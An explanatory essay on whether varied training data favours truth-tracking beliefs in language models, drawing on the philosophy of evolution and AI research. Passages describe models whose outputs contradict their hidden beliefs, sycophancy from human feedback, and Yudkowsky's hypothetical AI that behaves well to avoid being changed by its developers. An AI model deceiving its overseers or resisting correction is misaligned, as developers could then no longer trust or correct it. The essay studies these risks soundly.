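# Whether training on varied data selects for truth-tracking beliefs in AI systems

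## What does it mean for an AI system's beliefs to track the truth?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it by running it on an enormous number of examples, measuring how badly it does on each one, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it would do slightly better next time. The finished model often answers questions about chemistry, geography or tax law correctly, so it somehow contains information about those subjects, even though its developers did not write facts into it.

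Training reinforces whatever improves a system's score, and a system can score well without having an accurate picture of the world. Philosophers have long debated a similar gap in evolution, which favors whatever helps an organism reproduce, whether or not its beliefs are true. One suggestion is that variety narrows the gap, because a system that has to do well on many kinds of material and in many kinds of situation may have no easier way to succeed than getting the facts right. Whether this is so depends a good deal on how we define belief, tracking the truth and variety.

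### Beliefs in a language model

Here, a belief of an AI system means an internal state that carries information about how things are and guides the system's outputs across many situations. This definition is functional, meaning that it depends on what the state does, and it leaves aside whether the system is conscious. A chess program's record of where the pieces are would count as a belief if the program uses it to choose moves, evaluate positions and rule out illegal moves.

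Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs that track the truth. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by their statistics, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued a year later that a bare model only predicts sequences of words and so has no notion of truth or falsehood. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) say both arguments make the same mistake, because a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, telling true sentences from false ones could be a good way to predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that models have beliefs. They regard the question as largely empirical, because some circumstances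 favour representing the world accurately and others do not.

A year later, the same two philosophers proposed four conditions for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). An internal state is belief-like to the degree that it meets them. It should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that confidence in a sentence falls as confidence in its negation rises. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should actually use it, which experimenters can check by altering the state and seeing whether the answers get worse. The accuracy condition is sensible for identifying beliefs, but it is awkward here because, if only mostly accurate states count as beliefs, the definition partly settles whether training favours true ones. The functional definition above is less strict, since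 a state has to carry some information but can still be wrong quite often.

Another approach uses only the model's behavior, not its internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps an observer predict what the system does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, rounds of the bluffing game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to guess. They gave the model 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and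 used it to predict the rest.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that something belief-like organises the behaviour of strong models, at least in one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. But this consistency doesn't show that the beliefs are true, since a model with a firm but mistaken opinion about every patient would also pass.

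The test also does not settle the philosophical dispute, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have unified beliefs and would reserve the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, which is how this report uses it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief apply to language agents, which are programs that store plans and memories as English text and use a language model to act on them.

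### What a model outputs and what it represents

A model can output a sentence that it internally represents as false. The blog post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives the example of an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained largely on texts from the church. When a user asks about Copernicus, the chatbot might represent the sun-centred theory as probably correct but deny it to avoid angering a clergyman. Or it might represent the theory as false because the Pope rejects it, and say so, in which case its answer would be honest but still wrong.

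To examine a model's internal state directly, researchers train probes, which are small separate programs that predict whether a sentence is true from the model's internal activity while it processes the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of a set of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. The probes had evidently learned to detect some feature that accompanied truth in their training sentences but not in the negated ones.

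Later probes have not solved this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs contradicted their outputs, and found that the detectors reading internal activity did far worse on these than on models simply prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

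Part of the trouble may be that a model's beliefs change with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, located a direction in a model's internal activity that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, and then replayed role-play conversations to the model. The separation reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. Smolin and Wilder report a similar effect in reasoning, where about half the variation in the probability a model stated for a given case depended on which line of reasoning it had happened to generate beforehand. "The model's belief" can therefore mean a state that persists across contexts or one that lasts for a single conversation, and training may well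 shape the two differently.

### True, calibrated, tracking

Suppose a drawbridge is open to traffic 95% of the time, and a model answers "the bridge is open" whenever anyone asks. The model is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't track whether the bridge is open, because it would give the same answer if the bridge were closed.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this defect a precise form in 1981. In the summary of his theory in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* entry, a person S knows a proposition p when p is true, S believes it, and two conditionals hold:

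- If p were not true, S would not believe p.
- If p were true, S would believe p.

The bridge model fails because it would still believe the bridge was open even if the bridge closed. An over-cautious system has the opposite fault. If it reports "open" only when a camera gives a perfectly clear picture, it never sends a driver to a closed bridge, but on foggy days it fails to report that an open bridge is open.

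No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, including this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* doubts that the first conditional can handle every case of lucky true belief. The conditionals are still a useful test of tracking. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, notes that they cover only close possible worlds, meaning situations not very different from the actual one. A system with a camera can track the bridge through ordinary days even though a prankster with a photograph could fool it, so any claim that a system tracks the truth has to specify the range of situations it covers.

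Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right, is also distinct from tracking. The bridge model can be perfectly calibrated if it attaches "95% sure" to every answer. A system that watches the bridge and gets it right 99 times in 100 tracks well, but it is poorly calibrated if it always states 70% confidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports forecasting experiments in which the two diverged. Training a model to imitate example answers made it better at telling likely events from unlikely ones but worsened its calibration.

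A system may also preserve only some of the world's structure. An internal state that separates "passable" from "impassable" can put a bridge raised for a passing ship in the same category as one damaged by a flood. It tracks whether cars can cross but not why they can't, which matters for predicting how long the wait will be.

A language model's output can depend on past facts without responding to new ones. If the engineers had built the bridge in another town, the texts that mention it would have been different, and so would a model trained on them. But if the bridge closes this morning, a model that finished training last year and has no link to the outside will not change. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) draws this distinction. Such a model can inherit the effects of earlier human checking, but it can track only facts that left some mark on its training data.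 Search tools or sensors can allow later changes to affect its output.

### How selection works in evolution and in training

Selection pressure is the tendency of a process to keep some traits because they improve performance. In natural selection, organisms with certain heritable traits leave more offspring than others, so those traits become common over generations. Beliefs affect this process only through their effects on survival and reproduction. If perceiving foxes accurately keeps a rabbit alive, the genes behind that perception spread, but so do genes for bolting at every rustle if bolting works equally well.

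Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works on a single system and not on a population. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how it goes in pre-training, the first phase of building a language model. The developers feed in the opening of a passage, say "New Orleans is in", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula turns the probability of the actual next word, "Louisiana", into a penalty, the loss. The training program then calculates, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. Finally the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

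new θ = old θ − η × (∂L/∂θ)

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂θ is the slope for that parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The cycle then repeats with more text.

Gradient descent applies feedback more finely than evolution does. An organism survives or dies as a whole, so a useless trait can spread because it comes with a useful one, and a slightly useful trait can disappear through bad luck. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions of parameters at every step. An internal distinction that lowers the loss only a little can therefore develop, provided a path of small improvements leads to it. But gradient descent doesn't directly push a model to represent a fact that makes no difference to the loss, however important the fact is.

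### Log loss, reward and regret

Pre-training uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. If the next word was "Louisiana" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she really holds.

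A daily bulletin ends in "open" or "closed" to report the state of a bridge. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If the word is "open" on 95% of days, giving it 95% every day lowers the average to 0.20. A model that infers the day's state from earlier lines in the bulletin, such as those about ship traffic, and gives the right word 99% lowers it to 0.01. The constant prediction therefore achieves almost three quarters of the improvement, and only the rest depends on tracking. Even then, the model primarily tracks the bulletin's wording, and it tracks the bridge only as far as the bulletin is accurate, which matters once training text contains errors.

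Reward is a number that scores an output or an action, and training on reward makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. It can come from the result of a game, a program that checks answers, or people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

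Regret is how far an agent's success rate falls short of the best achievable one. Suppose a delivery robot always heads for the bridge and arrives on time on 95% of days. If a detour would get it there on time on the remaining days, the best achievable rate is 100% and the robot's regret is 5 percentage points. If there is no detour, no robot could beat 95%, so the regret is zero and knowing the state of the bridge would not help.

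Some regret may be tolerable anyway. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", meaning that they settle for what is good enough to succeed instead of seeking the best option. He thought the same of evolution. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) reproduces a passage from his autobiography in which he wrote that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough", by which he meant fitter than the competitors they beat. The robot's habit is good enough if customers accept nine punctual deliveries in ten, but not once a rival firm offers 99 in 100.

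### Three kinds of variety

The training distribution is the range of examples, tasks and environments on which developers train a system, with their frequencies. Its breadth is how varied it is, and that can mean quite different things:

- Variety of data: many different examples of one task. A model might learn to predict the next word in newspaper reports, ships' logs and engineers' notes about the same bridge.
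- Variety of tasks: different uses for the same facts. Planning a car journey requires the bridge to be down and sending a tall ship through requires it to be up, so the habit of assuming "open to traffic" no longer serves for everything.
- Variety of environments: the same task in different surroundings. A robot that makes deliveries in ten cities, in some of which the bridge is closed half the time, cannot rely on a habit that suited one of them.

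A model can read a million differently worded reports from a single town and never come across a bridge that behaves in another way.

The claim that training on varied data selects for true beliefs is too vague to test unless it specifies which truths, under which feedback, and over which range of situations. An experiment could check, for example, whether log loss on bulletins from fifty towns favours an internal state that separates open bridges from closed ones in similar towns. This might well be true of a model that has no representation of why bridges close.

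## Why think selection favours true beliefs, and why doubt it?

People often generalise from a few cases. A child who gets a stomach ache from one kind of red berry avoids other berries that look like it, which helps only if berries that look like a poisonous one tend to be poisonous too. In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked why our inborn sense of similarity should match the world in this way, and he found part of the answer in Darwin. Creatures that always generalise wrongly, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". The survivors pass on the sense of similarity that helped them predict well.

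Quine did not think human groupings matched nature's perfectly. Humans readily sort things by colour, although colour matters little in physics. He suggested that sorting by colour helps in finding food, and that science had to work out other groupings. His remark therefore supports the view that selection favours accurate beliefs about things that mattered to our ancestors' survival, but it leaves open whether it does so for other beliefs.

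Many philosophers have also argued that true beliefs tend to get people what they want. If a thirsty man walks behind a hill because he believes there is a well there, he gets a drink if he is right and has usually wasted his effort if he is wrong. Since evolution gave animals wants that mostly helped them reproduce, true beliefs should usually help them reproduce too.

True beliefs don't always help the people who hold them. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich described a man who knows when his flight leaves, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had got the time wrong, he would have lived. Accidents like this barely weaken the argument, because no way of forming beliefs could regularly benefit from them. Stich's more serious objection is that some errors are reliably beneficial.

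### Cautious errors

Stich's example came from experiments in which researchers fed rats a food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the food afterwards. If the avoidance expresses a belief that the food is poisonous, the belief is false. But a second dose of real poison could kill a rat, while a rat that avoids a harmless food misses a meal. A tendency to jump to this conclusion can therefore spread even if the conclusion is usually wrong.

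The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea in 2000 under the name error management theory. The rule behind it is easy to derive. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and let p be the probability, given its evidence, that a predator made the sound. If the animal flees from nothing, it pays a cost C_alarm in energy and lost feeding time. If it ignores a real predator, it pays C_miss. Counting a correct response as free, the average costs are:

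- fleeing: (1 − p) × C_alarm
- staying: p × C_miss

Fleeing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_alarm < p × C_miss. Collecting the terms in p shows that the animal should treat the threat as real when

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Suppose predators cause 20 of every 1,000 rustles, and missing a predator does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. An animal that always flees makes 980 false alarms. An animal that never flees misses 20 predators, which does as much harm as 1,980 false alarms. If we take fleeing to mean "predator" and staying to mean "no predator", the first animal is right 2% of the time and the second 98%, but the first suffers about half as much harm.

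Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett questioned that way of inferring beliefs from behaviour in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). An animal can act cautiously while holding accurate beliefs. It might correctly estimate a 2% chance that a predator is present, and run because 2% is above its threshold for fleeing. Similarly, people who buy fire insurance don't usually believe that their houses will burn down. McKay and Dennett reviewed proposed cases of useful false belief and concluded that most require only a cautious policy for action. They thought the best remaining candidates were positive illusions, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects.

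This reply shows that an animal can guard against harmful mistakes without false beliefs, but not that evolution produced accurate ones. An animal that accurately estimates the probability of a predator and flees whenever it passes 1% will flee on exactly the same occasions as an animal with an alarm that registers "predator" at that threshold. If these states only serve to trigger fleeing, selection on behaviour favours neither design, and the alarm probably takes fewer resources to build.

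However, even the alarm requires some information. An animal that could distinguish rustles with a 0.1% chance of a predator from those with a 10% chance would avoid many needless sprints. It would gain nothing from also distinguishing 10% from 90%, because it should run in both cases.

### One belief for many decisions

The difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of a predator matters once the animal has other decisions to make. Suppose failing to wake the group when there is a predator is nine times as bad as waking them for nothing, so the animal should wake them only if the chance of a predator is above 10%. Suppose also that abandoning a safe campsite is as bad as staying in a dangerous one, so it should abandon the camp only above 50%. At a 5% chance, the animal should move away from the noise but let the others sleep and keep the camp. If it stored only the verdict "predator", using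 the threshold that suits fleeing, it would wake everyone and abandon the camp at almost every rustle.

A system with a single accurate estimate only has to change its threshold when it faces a new decision or when the stakes of an old one change. If it stored a separate verdict for each decision, it would have to tune each new one separately and retune an old one whenever the stakes changed. This is the main reason to keep belief separate from decision, and it gets stronger as the decisions become more varied.

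Log loss, the penalty used in training language models, builds in this kind of variety. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that scoring rules which reward honest probabilities are weighted sums of the costs of simple threshold decisions. For a threshold c, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p has missed it at every threshold above p. Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) and adding up the misses gives

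∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = −ln p

which is the log loss. A model in pre-training is therefore in roughly the position of an animal that has to prepare for every ratio of costs at once, and a lean toward false alarms makes its score worse. Reward for one particular kind of decision gives no such protection.

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asked more generally when an organism benefits from tracking its environment. He proposed that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions it faces. If the same behaviour is best everywhere, an organism does better to have that behaviour fixed and save the resources a brain needs. Tracking helps when conditions vary in ways that matter to the organism but their link to what it can observe stays fairly stable.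 If that link varies too, tracking can become useless. For example, if rustling came from predators in one valley and wind in the next, and an animal moving between them couldn't tell the valleys apart, it would gain little from listening.

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny examined how tracking the environment could develop into belief. A cockroach runs when it feels the puff of air from a striking toad. Its internal state carries information about toads but is tied to one cue and one response. Sterelny contrasted this with "decoupled representation", an internal state that tracks some feature of the world without being tied to any particular behaviour. A person who knows where the leopard sleeps can avoid the place, warn a child about it, or go there with armed friends. Sterelny thought that hostile surroundings encourage decoupled representation because predators and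 rivals can hide or fake any single cue.

Both accounts explain why varied demands could favour accurate, general-purpose beliefs, but explaining why such beliefs would be useful isn't evidence that they arose. Accuracy also takes time and energy, and several crude signals may take less of both than one good estimate. Donald Hoffman's evolutionary games and later theorems on capable agents formalise conditions like these.

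### Plantinga's hominid

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a more radical objection in 1993. He imagined a prehistoric hominid called Paul who survives by running away from a tiger. Paul might want to be eaten, but run off to look for a better tiger because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. Or he might think the tiger is a friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the way to pet it is to run away. Any behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire, and in many of them the beliefs are false.

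Plantinga used this example in a larger argument against naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. Merricks (2002) outlines the argument in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*. Given naturalism and evolution, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low or impossible to determine. A person who accepts both therefore has a reason to stop trusting her faculties, and nothing removes that reason. She then has a reason to doubt everything they have led her to believe, including naturalism.

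To support the first step, Plantinga considered several ways in which beliefs might relate to behaviour, which Fitelson and Sober (1998) list in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. Beliefs might have no causal connection with behaviour. They might be by-products of behaviour or of its causes. They might cause behaviour through their physical form, whatever they mean. Their meaning might affect behaviour, but in harmful ways. Or their meaning might lead to useful behaviour, as it does in Paul's case, though the beliefs could still be false. Plantinga thought reliable faculties improbable in each case.

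The blog post *Plantinga on why he believes in God, dislikes the New Atheists* (2012) quotes Plantinga as saying that if naturalism and materialism are true, the chance that any particular belief is true "is about a half". If that is right, and a person has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸. But beliefs that come from the same eyes and the same memory are not independent. Someone who sees well enough to identify 900 trees correctly will probably identify the next hundred correctly too. The figure of a half also seems to come from assigning even odds when the probability is unknown, which does not justify such a precise conclusion.

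Fitelson and Sober's main reply to the story about Paul is that selection works only on variants that turn up. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Paul's beliefs are easy to describe, but Plantinga would have to show that mutations producing such minds were available in our ancestors. The same reply applies to neural networks, because gradient descent can reach only solutions that a path of small improvements leads to.

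The reply is stronger when situations vary. Paul's belief that he can pet an animal by running away from it gets him away from the tiger, but it would also make him run from his dog, unless he has a different false belief about dogs. He needs another false belief when the tiger is asleep between him and the river, and another when he teaches his children what to do. Each new situation requires another error that happens to produce the right behaviour, whereas believing that tigers are dangerous and wanting to live works in all of them.

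Training on varied data can't remove an error that makes no difference to behaviour. Fitelson and Sober discuss Plantinga's example of creatures who believe that each tree is a "witch-tree". The belief is false every time, but the creatures climb, burn and avoid trees exactly as we do, so no test of their behaviour with trees could remove the false part about witches. They still have an internal state that tracks trees, since it would change if the trees were gone. Variety therefore gives us more reason to expect states that track useful distinctions than to expect everything a creature believes to be literally true.

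Fitelson and Sober also object to asking whether our faculties are reliable overall, and would instead ask about each subject separately. Evolution might well produce good judgement about practical matters that affect survival and much poorer judgement about philosophy, theology and theoretical science, and psychologists have found systematic errors in human reasoning. A by-product can still be correlated with a trait that selection favours. For example, malaria resistance and anaemia occur together in some populations because the same gene causes both, although neither causes the other.

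In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded that a preliminary version of his argument confused the unconditional probability that our faculties are reliable with the probability given our background knowledge, but he maintained that the main argument was unaffected. He has two replies that do not depend on the example of Paul. One is that if beliefs are events in the brain, it is hard to see how their meaning, rather than their electrical and chemical properties, could affect what the body does. Selection would then improve the brain events without shaping what they mean.

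Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, answers that meaning may be conceptually linked to behaviour. If a brain state reliably sends a thirsty man south to a well, it is difficult to see how that state could be the belief that the water is to the north. If what a state means depends partly on what it does, then selecting for useful behaviour also selects for true beliefs, even if meaning causes nothing by itself. The functional definition of belief used for AI systems includes the same kind of link, since under it a state counts as a belief partly because of how it guides outputs.

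Plantinga's other reply is that we cannot use our faculties to show that they are reliable. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), he imagines a traveller on a distant planet who finds something like a radio that emits English sentences about matters she knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Since she has no idea where the device came from or what it is for, she shouldn't trust it. We should be similarly cautious about a newly trained model. But the part of the argument about self-defeat concerns someone who doubts all her faculties at once. It does not apply to people assessing a model, because they can compare its answers with observations made in other ways.

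Given his critics' replies, Plantinga lacks good grounds for saying that reliability is improbable, but the critics have not shown that it is probable in general either. They assess reliability separately for different subjects, which suggests that no general answer exists.

### Beliefs with no effect on success

Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins developed the division by subject in *Crossing the Milvian Bridge*. Constantine won a battle at Rome's Milvian Bridge in 312 and credited the Christian God. Griffiths and Wilkins call any link that would let us infer truth from success a Milvian bridge. To defend a class of beliefs on evolutionary grounds, one has to show that the facts those beliefs are about helped to explain why creatures that held them did well.

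They think everyday beliefs about the physical surroundings pass this test. Our ancestors avoided falling off cliffs by noticing where the edge was, so explaining such beliefs by their survival value does not compete with explaining them by their truth. Religious beliefs do worse. If belief in a watchful god helped groups cooperate, it would have done so whether or not the god existed, so the belief's success is no evidence that it is true, though this doesn't make it false.

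Scientific beliefs are an intermediate case. Being right about quarks did not help our ancestors have more children. Griffiths and Wilkins argue that science is supported indirectly, because people can use well-supported everyday beliefs to check instruments and methods, and then use those methods to reach conclusions far from everyday life.

A trained model can have the same kind of indirect support. If it learned a general method of weighing evidence on questions where mistakes increased the loss, it may apply that method to a question that never affected the loss and get the right answer. Whether it does so depends on how general the method is, and a model that memorised its answers has no method to apply.

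### "Reality hits back"

Some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, rely heavily on this kind of transfer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A faulty method of forming beliefs also produces bad predictions, until gradient descent corrects it. Questions about what the environment is like each have close to one answer, so training on very different problems pushes a system toward the same answers.

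Yudkowsky thinks goals differ from beliefs. A system can behave exactly as its developers want in every test and still have a goal that diverges from theirs elsewhere, and no failed prediction will expose the difference. He points to human evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for reproductive success. Humans worked out how to reach the Moon, but did not come to care about reproductive success as such.

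His colleague Nate Soares gives variety a more explicit role in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He says that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares capability to a well that systems slide into from many directions. The goal that capability serves is a "free parameter", and Soares sees no comparable well that would draw it toward what people want.

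The weak point in the argument that reality corrects false beliefs is that facts affect a model during training only through the training signal, which in pre-training comes from text. Suppose every almanac in a model's training data copies an old survey and gives a mountain's height as 2,431 metres, when the true height is 2,413. The model gets a lower loss by predicting 2,431. Separately representing the true height would lower the loss further only if it helped the model predict other texts, such as hikers' satellite readings. Adding more almanacs that copy the same survey would not correct the error.

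Human feedback has a similar limitation, which Yudkowsky describes elsewhere in his list. People who rate answers make predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. Training on the ratings therefore favours accurate beliefs about the raters, and a model may have to repeat their mistakes to score well. Only some training signals come close to what the argument requires. One example is a program that checks formal proofs, which will reject an invalid proof however many people find it convincing.

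The contrast between beliefs and goals also needs a qualification, because training penalises bad outputs whatever their cause. If developers penalise a model for insulting users, the model gets a higher loss whether the insult came from a false belief about manners or from a wish to offend. The defenders must therefore mean that training constrains goals less tightly than beliefs. For example, an AI trained to produce diamonds gets the same score whether it wants diamonds or wants to compute digits of pi and believes, correctly, that making diamonds will keep its developers from changing it.

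This argument resembles Plantinga's example of Paul and the tiger, with an unwanted goal in place of the false belief. Plantinga argued that behaviour leaves both belief and desire undetermined, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it leaves only desire undetermined. The difference could be justified because prediction tests beliefs separately from desires. A model in pre-training has to predict the next word across millions of subjects, and an odd desire cannot compensate for a wrong prediction. A system trained only on reward for its actions has less of this protection, because a mistaken belief and a strange goal could in principle cancel out.

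Steven Byrnes accepts much of the asymmetry in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He says people can use experiments, consistency and simplicity to find out that an idea is false, but have nothing comparable for finding out that an outcome is bad. Ideas can be checked perfectly from outside, however, only in narrow areas such as chess, video games and formal mathematics. In macroeconomics, law or military strategy, people depend a great deal on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice even when there are no known answers to check against. On this account, a learner in most fields can use reality to correct its beliefs only if it is already fairly good at judging them. Byrnes also notes that a person who notices a mistake can permanently drop the belief, whereas the models available when he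 wrote could accumulate such corrections only within a conversation or through further training.

Beren Millidge defends the opposite ranking in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model, which scores outputs, is often a small addition to a much larger network. Millidge also thinks that models learn human values very easily because people write about them so much. Byrnes illustrates the first argument by saying that he opposes making a super-plague but has no idea how to make one.

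Most of Millidge's evidence concerns a model's knowledge of human values. That knowledge consists of beliefs about people, so selection for accurate prediction should improve it along with knowledge of chemistry. He admits that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system, and that a powerful model trained against a weaker reward model may produce bad outputs that score well. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, chiefly because he expects future systems to discover new ideas and options without people checking each step, and doubts that their motives would stay the same as they do so.

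Soares had already said in 2022 that a model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way. Both he and Millidge expect capable models to have accurate beliefs about what people want, so good answers cannot settle their disagreement about what such models will do.

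## Does serving many goals favour accurate perception?

One accurate belief can guide many decisions, which is a good reason to expect selection to favour accuracy. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think this expectation is wrong, at least for perception. In their computer simulations of evolution, creatures with accurate perceptions could die out in competition with creatures that perceived only what was useful to them. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons help people manage their files although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. But his early models gave each creature a single goal, and much of the later debate is about whether the result holds for creatures with several.

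### Why accuracy can lose when there is one goal

The models compare encodings, which map states of the world to a creature's internal states. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty.

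Suppose saltiness runs from 0 to 100 and every level is equally common. Of 100 eggs, all hatch at level 50, and the number that hatch falls evenly to zero at levels 0 and 100. The frog has to choose between two pools.

A frog with only two internal states could use one for pools below a cutoff and the other for pools above it. Or it could use one for levels between 25 and 75 and the other for everything fresher or saltier. In that case, at least one of the two pools is middling three times out of four, and 75 eggs hatch there on average. If both pools are extreme, only 25 hatch. The overall average is 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures:

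| What the frog can sense | Average number of eggs that hatch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Whether the level is above 25 (the best single cutoff) | 56.25 |
| Whether the level is middling or extreme | 62.5 |
| The exact level | 66.7 |

A single cutoff preserves the order of the pools, since every pool in one group is saltier than every pool in the other. Sorting by payoff loses this order because nearly fresh water and very salty water produce the same internal state. An encoding that distinguishes only states with different payoffs is fitness-tuned, and Hoffman calls it an interface. It does better than the single cutoff here because the payoff is highest at intermediate saltiness. If saltier water were always better, the best interface would also be a single cutoff.

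A frog that sensed the exact level would do better still, but only by about four eggs. It would do worse than a frog using the interface if the extra sensing reduced its egg count by more than that.

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) models this trade-off in an evolutionary game. Two players take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. Strategies that score higher leave more offspring, and every bit of information a strategy uses lowers its score. In the simplest version, more food is always better. A player using one strategy sees the exact amounts, which takes about 20 bits for the three territories. A player using the other sees only whether each amount is above a cutoff, which takes 3 bits, and chooses first because this takes less time.

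With the best cutoff, about 58, the rival gets nearly 70 units on average, compared with 75.5 for choosing first with exact knowledge and 50.5 for choosing at random. One bit per territory therefore gives most of the benefit of exact knowledge. The exact strategy died out at most cutoffs unless acquiring information reduced the payoff only slightly.

Mark and colleagues then made 50 units of food the best amount, with payoffs falling on either side in a bell curve. Three strategies competed: one that used exact amounts, one that sorted them into three ordered bands, and an interface that sorted them into three groups by payoff. The ordered strategy could rank its middle band above its highest, so it did not have to treat more food as better. It still died out whenever the interface was present, because both had the same penalty for gathering information and the interface led to better choices.

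The exact strategy won if gathering its information used up less than about 4.3% of its expected payoff. Above that, the interface strategy won. The threshold fell to 2.8% in a game with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. Mark and colleagues concluded only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction.

*Computational evolutionary perception* (Hoffman and Singh, 2012) describes a more extreme case, where the payoff peaks at both 25 and 75 units. A creature with four internal states could divide the scale into equal quarters, which is a good way to estimate the amount. But the average payoff is the same in every quarter, so these perceptions don't help it choose. If it sorts by payoff instead, it chooses well, but its best estimate of the amount is 50 whichever state it is in.

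### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about two competitors that have the same encoding and differ only in how they choose between the sensations it gives them. People often cite the theorem as the general version of these results, but it makes a different comparison.

The strategy called Truth works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state has the highest payoff. Fitness-only averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

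Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The best food is rare. If the creature has sensation 1, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. If it has sensation 2, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. Truth takes sensation 1 to mean the food worth 4 and sensation 2 to mean the food worth 3, so it picks sensation 1. The average payoffs are

- sensation 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5
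- sensation 2: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6

Fitness-only picks sensation 2 and eats better.

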